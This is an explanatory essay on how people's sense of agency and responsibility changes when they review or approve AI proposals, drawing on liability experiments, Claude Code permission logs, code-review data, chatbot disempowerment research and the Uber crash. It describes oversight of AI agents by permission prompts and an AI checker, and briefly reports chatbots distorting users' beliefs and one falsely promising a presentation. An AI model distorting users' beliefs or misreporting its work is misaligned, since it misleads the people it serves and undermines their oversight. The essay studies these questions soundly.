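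Disagreeing with AI doesn't always have such serious consequences. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 Americans about a doctor whose AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual treatment. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and added 1,358 members of the German public and 248 German doctors, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts. In the story, a cancer patient is harmed after her doctor accepts or rejects the AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

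Tacconelli and colleagues report that accepting a recommendation of standard care seemed more reasonable than rejecting it, while accepting and rejecting unusual advice seemed about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects the standard dose gives an unusual one, so doctors who accept and reject the same advice also differ in the treatment they give. The table groups the same averages by the treatment the patient received.

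| Judges and dose given | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US public, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US public, unusual dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German public, unusual dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German doctors, unusual dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip.)

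Each group rated the doctor as more reasonable for giving either dose if the AI had recommended it. The difference was 0.42 points for both doses in the American sample. It was statistically significant in four of the six rows, all except German doctors judging a standard dose and the German public judging an unusual one. An AI's support therefore seems to protect a doctor somewhat, but much less than in the brain-bleed case. There the scan proved the AI right, whereas nobody in the chemotherapy story knows whether the other dose would have spared the patient.

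The protection may itself affect decisions. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on the double-reading study, argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI, and that patients face unnecessary tests and anxiety as a result. The juror experiments can't confirm this, because no radiologists took part. But there is now some evidence that having people decide before they see the AI's answer can reduce both overreliance and the blame for an honest disagreement.

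### An experiment that would connect the two

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that used priming or intentional binding on people reviewing an AI system's real proposals. The aircraft task by Berberian and colleagues comes closest, but people in that task couldn't refuse. The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* still relies on it as the main evidence that automation weakens binding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people supervise a real web agent, but they approved its actions by letting a recording play on, so there was no key press for researchers to time.

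A suitable experiment could use the billing task, in which participants would decide whether each customer stays on an old tariff or moves to a new one. They would make each decision with one key press, and a tone would confirm it 400 ms later. Each person would work under six conditions, in random order.

| Condition | What happens before the key press |
|---|---|
| Own choice | Nothing; the person picks "old" or "new" |
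| Hidden cue | "Old" or "new" flashes for 17 ms, then the person picks |
| Visible recommendation | The agent recommends a tariff, then the person picks |
| Approval | The agent proposes a tariff, and the person approves or rejects it |
| Required confirmation | The agent decides, and the person has to press a key to release the decision |
| Acknowledgement | The agent decides, and the person presses a key that has no effect on the decision |

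With only two tariffs, rejecting a proposal to move the customer has the same effect as picking "old". The recommendation and approval conditions would therefore differ only in whether people choose a tariff or evaluate a proposal.

Participants would also judge the same complaints alone several weeks earlier. The agent's proposals would then match a random half of those judgements and differ from the rest. Researchers should compare all decisions in each condition, including rejections, because people choose which proposals to accept.

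People would estimate the delay before the tone and separately rate their control over the key press and over the choice of tariff. Ten minutes later, some bills would show a randomly assigned saving or loss, and people would rate their responsibility for it. A quarter of the proposals would contain a mistake. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) studied 290 people who looked for themes in texts with different kinds of AI help. It used two measures that would be useful here. *Sensitivity* is how well people tell good cases from bad, and the *criterion* is how readily they say yes. A change that makes reviewers reject more proposals, good and bad alike, alters only the criterion.

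Half of the participants would learn at the start that they would have to explain some of their decisions to a supervisor. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations within the same people, the experiment would need about (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.3² ≈ 117 participants. Accountability would be compared between different people, so detecting an effect of the same size would take about 230 participants in each half.

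The theories expect different results when researchers compare approvals with people's own choices.

| Theory | Control over the click | Control over the tariff | Most telling result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator model | No change | No clear prediction | The source of the idea makes no difference if the tone is equally predictable |
| Selection fluency | Up if the agent agrees with the person's earlier judgement, down if not | Same direction | Hidden cues and visible proposals have the same effect |
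| Apparent mental causation | Down, because the agent is a visible rival | Down | Hidden cues raise agency, visible proposals lower it, and rejecting a proposal restores it |
| Cue integration | Slightly down | Down further | The drops match how reliable each cue was in a separate test |
| Social accounts | Little change | Down, along with felt responsibility | Responsibility falls most when people have to confirm |

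The random savings and losses would also test the account by Schreiner and colleagues, which predicts that people feel more agency over good results than bad ones, regardless of who made the proposal.

The comparison between recommendation and approval matters most for deciding whether key-press results apply to reviewers. If people feel about as much agency in both, and a little less than when they choose alone, the experiments with visible words are a fair guide to review. If agency drops much more with approval, then evaluating reduces people's agency in a way that those experiments couldn't detect, because everyone in them was choosing.

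The acknowledgement condition would test binding as a measure. Acknowledging a proposal involves the same movement and predictable tone as approving it, but gives people no control over the tariff. If people rate their control over the tariff much higher after an approval than after an acknowledgement, but binding is equally strong in both cases, researchers should stop using binding to study review.

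## Logs, interviews and cases from real use

People who work with AI agents routinely approve and reject proposals, and the software records their decisions. These logs cover far more people than any experiment, and the work usually matters to them. But the logs show only behaviour, not how much control people felt they had, because nobody asks them to rate it after each decision. People describe their feelings in conversations and interviews, but researchers can rarely check what they did.

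### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode it asks the user for permission as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, and suggests that many users click by reflex. But it also notes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, in which case approving nearly all of them is correct.

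The rate alone can't settle the matter. In this invented example, three reviewers each see 1,000 proposals and reject 30.

| Invented reviewer | Bad proposals | Bad ones rejected | Good ones rejected | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless, with a worse agent | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Clicks at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, so that researchers would know which proposal was bad. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

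If real users also stopped 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and rejected nothing else, 22 per cent of all prompts would have to be dangerous for them to reject 3 per cent, which is hard to believe. So either real users are more careful than the testers, or most of their rejections have nothing to do with danger. They may have wanted the agent to do something else.

Real users could well be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong because they knew they were being evaluated. The decline over a session is also uncertain. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so unless the timing of the dangerous command was random, the testers who met it late may have been more careless from the start. If the decline is real, it fits the idea that repeated compliance weakens a person's sense of agency, but boredom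 would produce the same decline.

Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, in which a second AI model, instead of the user, checks the agent's actions. That model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. The comparison doesn't include harmless commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

Users approve plans much less readily than permission prompts, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. They may read plans more closely, plans may need changing more often, or rejecting a plan may just be the usual way to ask for a different one. The billing employee receives proposals one after another, like permission prompts, but each one settles what will happen to a customer, much as a plan settles what Claude Code will do.

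### Approving in advance, interrupting later

According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97 per cent therefore excludes many actions that people authorised in advance without seeing them.

This becomes more common with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of them, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

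Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may replace refusals, because someone who approves every action can reject a bad one without interrupting. Longer turns also leave more time to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have behaved differently from the start.

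The reasons people interrupted give some support to Anthropic's reading. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because people wanted to take the next step themselves.

Interrupting an agent takes more initiative than clicking "reject", since the user has to do it without being prompted. Laboratory studies offer little evidence about this kind of control. In the aircraft experiment, people at the highest level of automation could only watch, and felt that they had caused very little. Someone who watches an agent and chooses not to stop it may feel more agency than those participants did, as people do in experiments on deliberately not acting.

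### Twice the code, and fewer comments

Programmers also review finished work. A *pull request* is a set of changes proposed for a shared body of code, which a colleague usually reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

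| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

Output rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment therefore rose from about 56 to 69 per cent.

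The details suggest that this happened because reviewers had more work and no more time for it, rather than because they cared less about code that a machine wrote. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company had labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to merging.

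Code quality apparently didn't collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-authored work with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 per cent, so He and colleagues are a little generous in calling the merge rate essentially flat. As with the permission prompts, silent approval could mean that the code was good or that nobody found what was wrong with it. Programmers can undo a mistake only after someone notices it, so these measures would miss any mistake that was still unnoticed, as the lost discount was until the customer called.

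*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed around 80 per cent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few very productive people rather than a general habit of accepting AI work without review. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 per cent before AI tools came into use, and it then fell below 30 per cent.

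*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with an AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the project went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members. The pattern was reversed for work by humans alone. The study defines "ownership" as a contributor's place in the project, so it can't show who felt that the code was theirs.

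None of these records includes a rating of responsibility, so they don't show whether a reviewer who approves forty pull requests without comment feels responsible for all of them or for none.

### Regret after sending the machine's words

Some people tell a chatbot how they felt after acting on its advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of *situational disempowerment*. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

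The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Someone who asks a chatbot what to text an ex-partner and replies "perfect" counts as potentially disempowered, even if the message expresses exactly what they think.

A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret. More than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because random guesses would be within one level 62.5 per cent of the time if the human ratings were spread evenly.

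Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, the researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret a message may never return to say so.

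In one group of around 50 such cases, people regretted sending messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to partners, former partners and relatives. The summary of this group suggests that some disowned the words ("it wasn't me"), some blamed themselves for not trusting their instincts, and some blamed the AI ("you made me do stupid things").

The phrases should be read with some caution, because an AI model wrote the summaries and Sharma and colleagues describe the quotations in them as illustrative, not verbatim. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which gives guidance on what appears to be the same tool under a newer name, says that such summaries are interpretations and sometimes "assume the worst". It is fairly safe to conclude that some people felt regret, since the researchers also checked for it separately.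 We don't know how many people blamed themselves and how many blamed the AI.

These cases differ from the writing experiments in when people disowned the text. The participants who received ready-made postcards placed them closer to "AI" straight away, before the postcards had any consequences. The chatbot users seem to have accepted the drafts readily and disowned them once a relationship had suffered. But this search would miss the successes, because someone whose borrowed message saved a marriage has no regret to report and may well remember the words as their own.

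User ratings also suggest that people dislike the results of depending on AI more than the dependence itself. In a separate set of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received an above-average share of thumbs up. Conversations in which people had acted against their values received a much lower share. Ratings were again above average when people had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

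### Feeling more capable

People who use chatbots every day often say that chatbots have given them more agency. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 51 such people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, studied between April and July 2025. Participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors.

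People most often reported being better able to shape their own lives. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her higher pay and the respect of male colleagues. Koh, also in Singapore, used it to learn about support for his autistic son and no longer felt "out of control" when dealing with clinicians. Such views changed little when AI made mistakes. A chatbot told Rhonda, an American business owner, that it would make a presentation for investors, then told her ten hours before the meeting that it had failed. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had helped her in more important ways, including escaping a religious cult.

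This is mostly compatible with the many experiments in which people felt less control when a machine did more, because those experiments measured a different kind of agency. Beacock and colleagues define agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world, and say explicitly that they don't mean the feeling of control over an action and its consequences. Charmaine could feel that an email wasn't really her doing and still feel that she had more control over her career. The comparisons differ too, since the experiments tested one task with and without help, while Charmaine compared her life now with her life before.

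One laboratory result does agree with the interviews. Players of the delayed steering game felt more in control when the computer turned their failures into successes, even though it was overriding them. Rhonda and Charmaine may be in a similar position, over months instead of seconds. The interview study didn't test whether participants' abilities had grown, and several doubted that theirs had. Travis, an American who used AI for data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

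The sample also favours positive accounts, since people who felt that a chatbot was taking over their lives might have stopped using it daily. Even so, some participants did not feel stronger. Isaac, who used AI only to look things up, said it made no difference because he had always felt in control of his life. Lila kept asking for new versions of her work emails and then blamed herself for the wasted time. People with little confidence in their own judgement tended to take responsibility for the AI's failures instead of shifting it to the machine.

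### Signing off at work

Professionals who put their names to AI output face consequences that most chatbot users don't. One participant in the same study, a German lawyer called Dagmar, used AI for translation in her practice although she found its errors hard to spot. She also feared that others would think her lazy for using it. A worry like hers about assigned responsibility could make someone check the output more carefully or just hide their use of AI.

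Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first impressions and came without reasons. Radiologists in only one department regularly worked the AI's result into their final judgement, after developing ways to question it. Those in the other two looked at the result and then relied on their own reading. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That experiment had deliberately built up their trust first, whereas the hospital's radiologists were using tools whose results often conflicted with their own impressions.

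In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed staff who use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. How far the staff relied on the score depended partly on what they knew about a family that wasn't in the model's data, and partly on pressure to meet their organisation's expectations. When a worker agrees with the score, this may reflect a judgement about the employer as much as about the child, which a log of the agreement wouldn't show.

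Interviews like these can show why a person went along with an AI suggestion, which logs and rating scales cannot. They are less reliable for learning how responsible the person felt when deciding, because professionals talking to a researcher have good reason to sound conscientious.

### The moral crumple zone

When something goes wrong, other people decide who was responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails a "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she points out that a car's crumple zone protects the person inside, whereas this one protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. She developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

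A later accident fits the pattern closely. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the system to wait a second before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had disabled the car maker's emergency braking while the system was driving. Uber had also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

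Vasquez was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. Investigators concluded that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A year later a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

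The car's safety operator was the only person to face criminal charges, although she had no say in how the software classified pedestrians, when it braked or how many people sat in the car.

One objection is that Vasquez was also the only person who could have prevented the crash in its last few seconds, and the board thought an attentive driver probably would have. If so, she deserved some of the blame, and "least control" describes her part in the system's design better than her part in the accident. Elish's supporters can reply that people are known to be bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and that Uber gave Vasquez this job alone. These are reasons to hold others responsible too, but they don't remove her share of the blame.

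The idea of a crumple zone also needs a standard for how much blame is fair, because without one any punishment of an operator can look like an example. Douer and Meyer's measure is one possible standard, but it describes a person's average contribution over many cases and would be of little help in judging six seconds in Tempe. People also don't always blame the human. In experiments by Meier and colleagues, they blamed whichever party had broken a norm, machine or human. Mock jurors were more lenient toward a radiologist when the AI had missed the same bleed. Companies can also pay through settlements, as Uber did with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

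The case shows only the responsibility that others assigned to Vasquez. A guilty plea is a bargain with a prosecutor, so it can't show how responsible Vasquez felt. The billing employee could be blamed in the same way on a smaller scale, with their name in the audit log, only a two-line summary to work from and too many complaints to check each one. Whether they deserved the blame would depend on facts missing from the log, such as whether they could open the old contract and how many minutes the company allowed for each complaint.
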